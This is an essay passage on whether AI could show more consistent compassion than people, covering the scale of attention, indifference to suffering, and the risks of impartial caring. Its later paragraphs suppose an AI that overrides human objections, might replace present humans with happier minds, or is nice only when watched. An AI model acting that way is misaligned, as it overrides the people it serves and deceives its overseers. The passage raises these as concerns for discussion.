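Human sympathy is hard to spread across many people. Someone who gave one second's thought to each person alive would need about 250 years. An AI that runs as many copies at once could give everyone a minute of undivided attention every day with about 5.6 million copies working around the clock:

8,000,000,000 minutes ÷ 1,440 minutes in a day ≈ 5,600,000.

An AI might be less inclined than people to ignore suffering. People often stop noticing it because sympathy makes it unpleasant to watch. If an AI wanted to relieve suffering but felt no distress at the sight of it, it would gain nothing by ignoring a beggar or persuading itself that he was a fraud. It also wouldn't get tired, and it could count a thousand deaths as a thousand times as bad as one, which people seldom manage.

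A designer could aim for these possibilities, but present models, which have largely copied people's inconsistent attitudes to animals, show little sign of them so far. Soares's imagined AI, which is nice only to people on camera, would also ignore everyone else, in a way nobody had thought to test for.

People might dislike being governed by an AI that cared more consistently than they do. If it gave real weight to every creature that can suffer, it would probably want to end factory farming at once, and many people would object. It might also conclude that insects deserve more of its help than humans do because there are so many of them. If its impartiality extended to minds that don't exist yet, it would have no special reason to keep the present eight billion people if it could replace them with happier ones. Humans who hope that an AI will keep them are hoping for some of the partiality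 that a mother shows when she refuses to exchange her child for a happier one.
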